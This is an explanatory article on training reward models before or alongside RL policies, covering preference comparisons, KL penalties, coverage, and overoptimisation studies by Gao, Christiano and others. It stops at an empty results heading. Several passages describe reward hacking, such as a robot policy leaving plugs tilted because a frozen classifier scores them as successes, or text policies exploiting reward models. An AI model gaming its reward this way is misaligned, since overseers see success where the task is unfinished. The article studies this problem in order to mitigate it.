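# Training a reward model and an agent at the same time

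## Reward models, policies and the order in which they are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number for how well it did (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, so engineers train a second program, usually on human judgements or examples of the task done well, to calculate it. They can finish training this scoring program first and hold it fixed while the acting program trains against it, or they can train both in the same run, each on the other's current output.

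The *policy*, or agent, is the program that acts. Given what has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. The *reward model* scores what the policy does and stands in for a person's judgement during training. Both are usually neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) present this arrangement as a general research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce one. If the second assumption holds, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves. Separating the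 two also means that the user does not have to comment on every action, and that when behaviour goes wrong, engineers can test the reward model on its own to see which network is at fault.

*Event2Reward* (2026) trains a real robot arm to seat a plug in a socket. The arm starts with the plug in its gripper and has at most 190 steps. It succeeds when the plug is fully seated, as judged by a human operator. The policy turns each camera image into the next small movement. An operator cannot comfortably watch every attempt that training needs, so a reward model judges the attempts instead. *PAKT* (2026) describes a simple reward model for four similar assembly tasks. This *success classifier* is a network that takes an image from the wrist camera and outputs the probability that the task is complete. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the probability is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. It therefore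 receives the same reward for a plug that only looks seated and scores 0.86 as for one that is fully seated. Only *grounding*, a label or check from outside the training loop such as the operator's own verdict, can expose such an error.

### From comparisons to scores

A yes-or-no verdict works for whether a plug went in, but less well for which insertion was gentler or which summary of an article is better, and people are poor at putting numbers on such things. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, and found that the ratings drifted over a training run as labellers adjusted to the changing policy's output. They switched to *preference comparisons*, in which a person only says which piece of behaviour is best. For example, an operator might watch one clip of the arm sliding the plug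 straight in and another of it scraping the rim and succeeding on the third push, and pick the first.

Turning many such choices into a score for each clip takes a statistical model, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls the backbone of reward modelling. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of the two clips. The probability that a person prefers A is

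$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1 this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training then compares that forecast with what the person actually chose. The *loss*, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

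$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the operator picks A and 1.31 if the operator picks B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome the operator didn't pick, which is 0.27 if the operator picks A and 0.73 if the operator picks B, so surprising answers change the scores most.

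The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons can never fix the absolute level. Engineers have to set it by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted all scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The convention matters more when the reward model keeps changing, because a score of 5 from one version may not mean the same as a 5 from the next.

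Comparisons also lose information about how much better one option is than another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives a small example. An evaluator always values one kind of action at 1, and values another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when the evaluator overlooks its merit. Comparisons favour the first kind by 60 to 40, although the second kind's average value is four times as high.

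### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Language models fit the same scheme. The policy is the language model, its input is a prompt, its actions are the successive pieces of text, and the reward model scores the finished response. The policy starts as a model that already writes fluent text, and the reward model's training data usually contains little besides that starting model's output. The scores become less reliable as the policy's responses grow less like that output.

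The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a charge for departing from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues train the policy $\pi$ not on the raw score $r$ but on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\rho$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would have written a certain response once in a thousand times and the policy now writes it twenty times in a thousand. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the response loses 0.3 points. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name.

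Under this rule, the best policy makes $\pi(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model finds two responses equally likely, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy chooses the first over the second 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it prefers the first by about 22,000 to 1. If that one-point difference is an error in the reward model, the policy now acts on the error almost every time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, so the arbitrary level of the scores does no harm here. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a policy for cheerful text with no penalty, it ended up writing strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily". This is *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where a higher learned reward still means better behaviour. The penalty limits overoptimisation but doesn't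 correct the reward model's errors.

### On-policy and off-policy data

*On-policy* data are samples of what the policy does now. All other data are *off-policy*, including recordings of an earlier version of the policy, a different robot or a person. Early in training, the arm mostly misses the socket. Later, it may leave the plug tilted and three-quarters in, which rarely happens in the early recordings. A reward model trained on those recordings is then scoring behaviour that differs from its training data. This change is called *distribution shift*, and the early recordings had poor *coverage* of the policy's later behaviour.

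Labelling on-policy data trains the reward model on what the current policy does, but not on outcomes that have not happened yet. Leike and colleagues want the reward model to be accurate off-policy as well, partly so that it can steer towards good behaviour the agent has not tried, and partly because nobody wants to wait for some outcomes, such as a robot breaking its own hardware, to happen before labelling them.

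### Three schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules, called offline, periodic and online, for training a language model and its reward model. The schedules are described below in slightly more general terms.

```
SEQUENTIAL TRAINING
    collect behaviour from the starting policy
    get human labels for it
    train the reward model, then freeze it
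    repeat:
        let the policy act
        score the result with the frozen reward model
        update the policy
```

```
PERIODIC RETRAINING
    repeat for each round:
        collect behaviour from the latest policy
        get human labels; add them to all earlier labels
        train a reward model on everything so far, then freeze it
        train a policy against it
```

```
JOINT TRAINING
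    repeat:
        let the current policy act
        get labels for a small batch of what it did
        take a small step on the reward model
        score behaviour with the updated reward model
        take a small step on the policy
```

Asghari and colleagues use batches of 64 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their periodic version collects 400 batches per round, about 25,600 comparisons, and then retrains both networks from their initial parameters on all the data so far. Shorter rounds give better results but require more computation, because both networks are retrained every round. Joint training avoids this repetition by continuing to train the current networks.

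The schedules overlap. Ziegler and colleagues called their method online, yet it retrained the reward model only once before policy training began and 19 more times during a run of two million episodes, each time starting afresh on all the labels collected so far. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a loop that adds a single new comparison, refits the reward model to the whole collection and then solves for the policy, which amounts to periodic retraining with the shortest possible round. All of these schedules differ in how long the policy trains against an unchanged reward model. Casper and colleagues explain that this interval is hard to set, because refreshing the labels too often wastes some of the information in them, while refreshing them too seldom lets the policy move into regions where the scores are unreliable.

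### What "joint" can mean

Researchers use the word for arrangements that have little in common beyond their timing. The pseudocode above alternates between updating two separate networks, with labels from people or some other outside judge. The two networks do not compete, because a more accurate reward model also helps the policy.

Imitation learning often trains the policy against a *discriminator* instead. Someone guides the robot arm through a few dozen good insertions, and the discriminator, a classifier, learns to tell these demonstrations from the policy's own attempts. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a loop that collects and stores experience, updates the discriminator, and then updates the policy. A common choice of reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a movement came from the demonstrations.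 *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that as either the policy or the discriminator improves, the other's task becomes harder. An insertion with $D = 0.7$ earns 1.20, but if the next discriminator update lowers $D$ to 0.4, the same insertion earns 0.51. A reward whose value for the same behaviour changes during training is called a *non-stationary reward*. Every form of joint training has one, but this adversarial form is the only one in which the reward falls because the policy has improved.

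Finally, one network can serve as both policy and reward model. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a shared network that had separate outputs for writing and scoring. They hoped that a reward model trained alongside the policy would stay strong enough to resist exploitation, but they could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for scoring and two million episodes for writing, so maintaining the quality of the scoring required repeated training on the same few labels, which made the network overfit to them.

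Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, had more success by treating judging as another text-writing task and training a single model as both "player" and "referee" with one algorithm. Their model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, slightly above the 83.55 of the separate reward model it replaced. It was also about nine times the size of Ziegler's model, so the change of format may not be the only reason it did better than Ziegler's. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) similarly trains one model to reason and to write the criteria for grading the reasoning, and the updates from both roles change the same parameters.

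### How the order changed

Early work with deep networks trained the reward model and the agent at the same time. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, with people comparing clips of the agent's current behaviour. A year later, Leike and colleagues described a design in which the reward model learns from the user while the agent "concurrently" learns from the reward model. They gave this design because agents had learned to exploit reward models that no longer changed. A user who is still giving feedback can notice the exploit and correct it.

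Research on language models reversed the order, and the turning point was a paper by Ziegler and colleagues. On their harder task, summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained with online data collection in 64% of cases according to the results table (the introduction gives 71%). On simpler style tasks, the models trained with and without it did equally well. Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model between batches, chiefly because of label quality. By the time they had identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. They also failed to notice in time that labellers were rewarding summaries that copied whole sentences.

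Stiennon and colleagues adopted the batches the following year. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. But the researchers had also trained and supervised the labellers much more closely, so the schedule cannot be the only reason for the agreement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then established the pipeline's familiar three stages for OpenAI's InstructGPT: imitate human demonstrations, train a reward model on comparisons, and train the policy against it. They note that the last two stages can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through the first stage. Liu and colleagues now describe reward modelling followed by policy training as the standard framework.

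Asghari and colleagues have since returned to joint training for language models. They report that their online method, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matches sequential training on 200,000. Some of that gain comes from how the method chooses which responses to compare. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because a simulator returns labels immediately and needs no supervision, the experiment avoided the difficulty that led Ziegler and colleagues to collect labels in batches.

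## Why a reward model trained first needs specially collected observations

In sequential training, the reward model's data must already include behaviour that the policy will only show later, such as the tilted plugs that early recordings of the arm rarely contain. Someone has to produce those observations deliberately.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of some behaviour $x$ in the collected data, $\pi(x)$ its share in what the trained policy does, and $e(x)$ the reward model's error on it. The average error on the collected data is the sum of $\mu(x)e(x)$ over all behaviours. The policy meets a different average, the sum of $\pi(x)e(x)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(x)$ connects the two:

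$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}\,\mu(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x \mu(x)\,e(x), \qquad C = \max_x \frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

The reward model's average error under the policy is at most $C$ times its average error on the collected data, where $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy has made any behaviour more common than it was in the data. $C$ equals 1 only when every behaviour has the same relative frequency under the policy as in the data.

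Suppose a success classifier is wrong on every tilted plug and right on everything else. Tilted plugs make up 1% of the recordings, so its average error is 0.01, and it would be 99% accurate on held-out recordings. A policy trained against this classifier ends up leaving the plug tilted in 60% of attempts. Then $C$ is 0.60 / 0.01 = 60, and the classifier's average error on the policy's attempts is 0.6, the most the bound allows. If the recordings contain no tilted plugs, the denominator of $C$ is zero and there is no bound. The classifier still outputs a number for a tilted plug, but nothing in the data constrains that number, and its accuracy depends on how the network happens to generalise from the plugs it was trained on.

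Training on a reward readily produces jumps like the one from 1% to 60%, because it moves the policy towards whatever scores well. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of response 1% of the time, and the reward model overrates that kind by half a point, all else being equal. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy favours these responses by a factor of $e^{r/\beta} = e^5$, about 148, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is only about 2.1 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural ones). The penalty restrains the average of the logarithm of $\pi/\rho$, but the bound depends on the largest ratio, which can be large even when that average is small.

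The damage is harder to notice when the reward model underrates a good response. If the score is half a point too low, the policy almost stops producing that response, and a frozen reward model never gets the evidence that would correct the score.

One response to poor coverage is pessimism, which means lowering the score of any behaviour on which there is little data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues showing that, for simple (linear) reward models, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The guarantee for the pessimistic policy still requires the data to meet a coverage condition.

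### Overoptimisation, measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains for too long against a frozen reward model. The experiment would have needed an enormous number of human labels, so they replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then froze each proxy and optimised a language model against it while recording the gold score.

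They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

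The fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. $\alpha$ determines the early gain, and $\beta$ determines how quickly it erodes. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at which the gold score peaks and the peak score itself. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at values up to 60,000.

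Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data also raised the gold score, though the constants did not follow a clean rule. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The small datasets lacked variety, which extra training could not supply. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this setup, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

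The falling part of the curve is the evidence for a coverage problem. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking responses with high proxy scores would partly select for noise. The true reward would then rise by only a fraction of the proxy's rise (half, if reward and noise vary equally), but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that distribution shift causes most of the decline. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. They did not test this explanation separately.

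The same formula predicts what periodic retraining should be worth. Split a run that covers a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds with a fresh reward model for each, and add up the rounds:

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The gain from $k$ rounds is $\beta d \log k$, so going from four rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to four. This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues left the multi-round experiment to others. Under these assumptions, retraining doesn't change $\alpha$, so it doesn't reduce losses from noisy labels.

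*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model: how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers rises and then falls. The reinforcement learning formula fits these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

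Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the amount of data, and Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their theoretical model every response has its own independent true reward. If nobody has compared a response with anything, the labels on other responses reveal nothing about it, and its expected reward is just the average. A policy can then gain only by choosing among responses that appear in the comparisons, of which $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$. The best of $2M$ random draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

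$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. Ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 nats of extra divergence.

Real reward models generalise from one response to another, so Aouad and colleagues checked the rule in an updated version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, the square root of $\log M$ rises by about 40%, and the peak gold score followed it closely ($R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to $M$). Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well for that proxy, at 0.990. Under either fit, collecting more samples from the starting model is a slow way to make a frozen reward model safe to optimise against. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting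 of sampled responses, without training a policy, and the theory assumes that nobody looks at the rewards when choosing which pairs to compare.

### Staging the near-misses

If adding more data helps so slowly, engineers can instead collect the observations that matter. The robot system in *PAKT* is a simple example. Before any policy training, an operator steers the arm by remote control through short runs and holds down a button whenever the part is properly in place. Frames recorded while the button is down count as successes, and all the others count as failures. Each task gets about 1,500 positive frames and 3,000 negative ones. The operator stages failures that look like successes, such as parts that are only partly inserted or sit unevenly, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. The engineers then train a classifier on these frames and don't update it during reinforcement learning.

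This takes little time. At ten frames a second, the rate at which the policy acts, 4,500 frames take seven and a half minutes to record, plus the time needed to set up the failures. The work has to be repeated for each task, because success looks different in each one and each has its own classifier. On all four tasks, the final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of evaluation trials. However, all the systems that *PAKT* compares used classifiers of this kind, so the comparison does not show how much the staged failures contributed.

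The method misses any failure that the operator did not think to stage. Singh and colleagues had already found policies that exploited a fixed classifier in 2019. This is probably less of a problem for the tasks in *PAKT*, because the part is already in the gripper, the cameras sit on the wrist, and a part can be nearly in a slot in only a limited number of ways. An operator also watched the training and took over when the arm lost alignment or behaved unsafely, which must have kept the policy away from some of the unusual situations where a fixed classifier is least reliable.

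### Annotating recordings afterwards

Staging observations is infeasible when the task is "do whatever the person asks". Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which used agents in a simulated playroom. A person gives instructions, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it in the bath tub", or asks questions, and the agent, already trained to imitate people, tries to comply.

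Raters labelled a large set of recorded episodes later. They watched each five-minute episode and clicked on moments where the player made or lost progress, about 14 times per episode. In total they made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or some 30,000 hours of play. Whole episodes are hard to compare because each has its own room and its own requests, so the reward model learned from pairs of moments within a single episode. A positive mark between two moments implies that the later one is better. The model assigns each moment a value $U$ by the same Bradley–Terry method as before, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in $U$.

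Abramson and colleagues widened the coverage in two ways. First, they recorded different kinds of player. Pairs of people supplied long stretches of competent behaviour that the agent could not yet manage, while sessions in which a second person took over from a failing agent supplied mistakes and their corrections. Second, they created artificial failures with almost no extra work. For about a third of the episodes, they swapped the instruction for one from another episode, so that good behaviour became wrong for the request, or replaced what the agent had said with a line from elsewhere.

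The agent trained on the resulting reward succeeded in 89% of live sessions with people, or 93% of the human success rate. But Abramson and colleagues describe their annotation process, like most others in reinforcement learning, as "expensive, dynamic, and local". The reward model is useful only near the behaviour that people have annotated, so they have to annotate new behaviour as the policy changes.

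They tried one such extension, on requests to build a tower. They annotated 55,000 episodes from the imitation-trained agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes from that new agent and repeated the process. The second agent was better than the first and scored higher than people on this task. Part of the improvement may come from having twice as many labels, since they didn't test the effect of adding 66,000 more episodes from the original agent instead.

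Another problem with recording in advance is that the recorded person can't respond to the agent. During reinforcement learning, the agent practises against replays of old sessions, so if it asks which tissue roll the person means, it gets no answer. The training therefore cannot teach the back-and-forth of a conversation, however accurately the reward model scores it.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

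A person who stages failures has to guess which situations the policy will reach. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) replaces this guesswork with a search algorithm. Its method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment that predicts what each action will lead to. It then uses this model to generate hypothetical sequences of behaviour, shows them to a user, and trains the reward model on the user's labels of good, neutral or unsafe. No agent acts on the learned reward until the user is satisfied with the reward model.

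Each imaginary sequence $\tau$ is the solution of

$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the environment model assigns to the sequence and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ in turn:

- disagreement among several reward models trained on the same labels, to find sequences whose score is uncertain;
- high predicted reward, to find behaviour that the reward model wrongly likes;
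- low predicted reward, to add dangerous situations that ordinary data rarely contain;
- distance from everything labelled so far, for variety.

The search for high predicted reward addresses coverage most directly, because it generates the kind of observations that a policy would later seek out, those the reward model scores highest. For the plug, it might generate an image of a tilted plug that the classifier rates at 0.99. The user labels the image a failure, and training on that label corrects the error before the arm has moved.

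In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent that used it never entered one. The methods Reddy and colleagues compared it with recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But the users in these experiments were simulated, so the labels didn't reflect the confusion that a strange, half-realistic video might cause in a person. The constant $\lambda$ is there to limit that confusion. At zero, the search can return sequences that make no sense to the user, and at high values it returns only ordinary ones.

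Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the exercise with paid human contractors and a first-person task of collecting objects in a 3D world. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning, but with real labels and a more complicated world, it did not match the perfect record from the toy task.

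ReQueST's main drawback is that it needs an environment model, and gaps in that model limit what the user can label. Reddy and colleagues trained their model on trajectories from random policies, which would be dangerous to collect with real hardware. Rahtz and colleagues used safe human play instead. A model trained only on safe play has less information for simulating accidents, and the user cannot label an accident that the model fails to simulate.

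### Sampling from the model to be tuned

With language models, a natural precaution is to have people compare responses written by the model that is about to be trained, so that the reward model at least starts out with good coverage. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, describe this as the ideal but add that industry usually relies instead on ready-made collections of comparisons, which mix responses from many sources. These collections need no new labelling, but Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, warn that engineers fit the reward model to a closed set of preferences, often train the policy as a separate step, and assume that a rising score means a better model. They put reward models' typical accuracy on held-out comparisons at 60% to 75% at best, and that figure measures accuracy on the collected data, not on the policy's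 output.

Krishna and Sahoo tried a compromise that needs no new labels. They paused training, had the policy answer prompts from an existing collection of about 75,000 comparisons, and selected the 2,000 comparisons whose responses most resembled the policy's own. They trained the reward model on those, resumed policy training, and then repeated the process once. They tested four versions of the selection rule. After the second pass, Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the resulting policies 53% to 59% of the time over a policy whose reward model had trained on 2,000 random comparisons. Against a policy whose reward model had used all 75,000, two of the four versions won 55% of the time and the other two only 41%. The policy was GPT-2 medium, a very small model by current standards, and there were only two passes, so these results are suggestive at best. The selection also changed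 as the policy did, with 29% to 49% of the chosen prompts differing in the second pass. This method can only select comparisons that somebody has already made, so it doesn't help if the policy writes something unlike anything in the collection.

Even fresh samples from the starting model show only what the policy writes at the start of training. If the starting model writes a certain kind of response once in 100,000 times, there is a two-in-three chance that none appears among the 40,000 responses in 20,000 comparisons. Yet with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that overrates such responses by 1.2 points is enough to make them 60% of the policy's output.

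### The case for collecting first

Engineers still use sequential training despite these difficulties, partly because they can examine a finished reward model before any agent acts on it. Abramson and colleagues took a recorded episode in which the agent had answered a question correctly and substituted wrong answers to see how the reward model scored them. It gave the correct answers positive rewards and the wrong ones negative rewards, with smaller penalties for plausible mistakes than for nonsense. If the check had failed, they could have fixed the reward model without wasting a training run. When the reward model changes at every step, such a check applies only to the version tested.

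Inspecting the reward model can miss the same cases that its training data missed. The classifier that fails on tilted plugs scores 99% on a held-out test. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, but found only weak evidence for this. A good inspection therefore needs cases chosen to make the reward model fail, and someone must again think of those cases or search for them.

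Safety is the stronger argument because, as Leike and colleagues pointed out, people labeling on-policy behavior can label an accident only after it has happened. ReQueST and staged failures let people label examples of an accident before a real one happens.

Labels collected in advance can also be reused. A fixed set of comparisons lets researchers change one thing at a time, as Aouad and colleagues did when they trained proxies of three sizes on the same comparisons in the same order. Abramson and colleagues note that this is normal in other branches of machine learning, where people label images once and researchers experiment on them for years. In joint training, each run produces its own data, so two runs with different settings also differ in what people labelled. Old labels remain correct when the policy changes, but fewer of them apply to behavior the policy still produces.

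### What joint training removes

Joint training removes the need to guess in advance which behaviours the policy will reach, such as the tilted plug. If a fraction $w$ of the reward model's training data comes from the current policy, every behaviour $x$ has a share of at least $w\,\pi(x)$ in those data, so the ratio $C$ cannot exceed $1/w$. When half the data are on-policy, the reward model's average error on the policy's behaviour is therefore at most twice its average error on the training data, whatever the policy does and whatever the other half contains. This limit holds only while the data stay current. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that their agents did worse when all the labels came from the beginning of training.

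However, the bound multiplies an error, and joint training alone does not make that error small. When the arm starts leaving 60% of its plugs tilted, about 60% of each new batch of recordings shows tilted plugs, and the classifier is wrong about all of them until somebody labels them as failures. Each label takes as much effort as one gathered beforehand. If the person looking at the camera image can't tell a tilted plug from a seated one, the labels will be wrong too. The reward model can then have perfect coverage, match every label, and still reward the arm for a plug that isn't seated.

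## Learning from human comparisons of the agent's current behaviour

To keep a reward model up to date with the policy, people must judge the policy's behaviour during training, but there is far too much of it for anyone to watch it all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked in which clip better things happened. People judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest.

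### Three processes running at once

The algorithm runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulator. The reward model scores every step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the total.
2. A selection routine cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks one, calls them equal or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that the person can't judge.
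3. Another routine refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The acting process sends recorded behaviour to the selection routine, the person's answers go to the refitting routine, and the new reward model parameters go back to the acting process. No process has to wait for another, so the policy keeps training against the latest reward model even when a labeller takes a break. However, people label at uneven rates, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that this sometimes concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

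The person judges whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore gives a score $r(o,a)$ to each observation $o$ and action $a$, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the sums over the two clips:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o^A_t, a^A_t) - \sum_t r(o^B_t, a^B_t)\Big).$$

A clip in the robotics experiments contains 15 to 60 steps, and one answer doesn't show which steps determined the person's choice. The reward model can learn this only from many answers about clips that share some steps and differ in others. Even so, clips were a better use of people's time than single frames, which would have needed many more comparisons for the same result.

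At the start, neither the reward model nor the policy has been trained, so people compare clips of the policy moving at random. In the robotics experiments, these clips accounted for a quarter of all comparisons. The labelling rate at step $T$ was then proportional to $2{,}000{,}000/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$, so it fell to half its initial value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. This schedule produces a usable reward model early and keeps some labels for behaviour that appears later. For Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on its first 500 comparisons for 200 passes before they began training the policy, because a policy trained on arbitrary scores might learn bad behaviour that later training would not correct.

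### Design choices for a moving reward

Every refit of the reward model changes the reward, which influenced Christiano and colleagues' choice of policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning. These methods run the current policy for a short stretch, score that stretch, make the actions that did better than expected more likely, and discard the data. The newest reward model scores the next stretch. The only thing that carries over from the old reward is the algorithm's running estimate of what reward to expect, which has to catch up.

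Nearly all the settings for these methods came from earlier work with fixed rewards. Only the *entropy bonus* in the robotics experiments, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action random, was retuned. The robotics algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, limits how far the policy can move in one update and relies on this limit to keep the policy exploring, which can fail when the reward changes. If the robot arm has settled on pushing the plug straight down and the refitted reward model then gives a higher reward for tilting it first, a policy that has stopped trying other movements won't discover the change.

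They also rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, so that refitting the reward model wouldn't shift the arbitrary level of the scores. In the Atari experiments, they refitted the model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that the many old labels wouldn't outweigh the new ones.

Other choices deal with labels that are few and sometimes wrong, so they would make sense for a fixed reward too. The algorithm trained an *ensemble* of three reward models and used the average of their rescaled scores as the policy's reward. Each model trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, with a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) held out to check for overfitting. The algorithm adjusted a penalty on large parameters to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

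The formula for predicting an answer also changed. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(\text{difference}) + 0.05.$$

Suppose the model puts clip A ahead by 8 points and the labeller hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula the loss is 8, and the next update shifts the scores strongly toward the mistaken answer. Under the adjusted formula the loss can't exceed $-\ln 0.05$, about 3, and the update is close to zero when the difference is that large. However, the model also learns little from a surprising answer that is right.

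The ensemble also helped choose which clips people saw. The selection routine drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed, had each reward model predict which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues specify in the conference version that the candidates came from the agent's latest behaviour. The open-source library imitation, which includes an implementation of the algorithm, also takes the newest recordings first, and users can add some partly random behaviour.

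### Results with 700 to 5,500 comparisons

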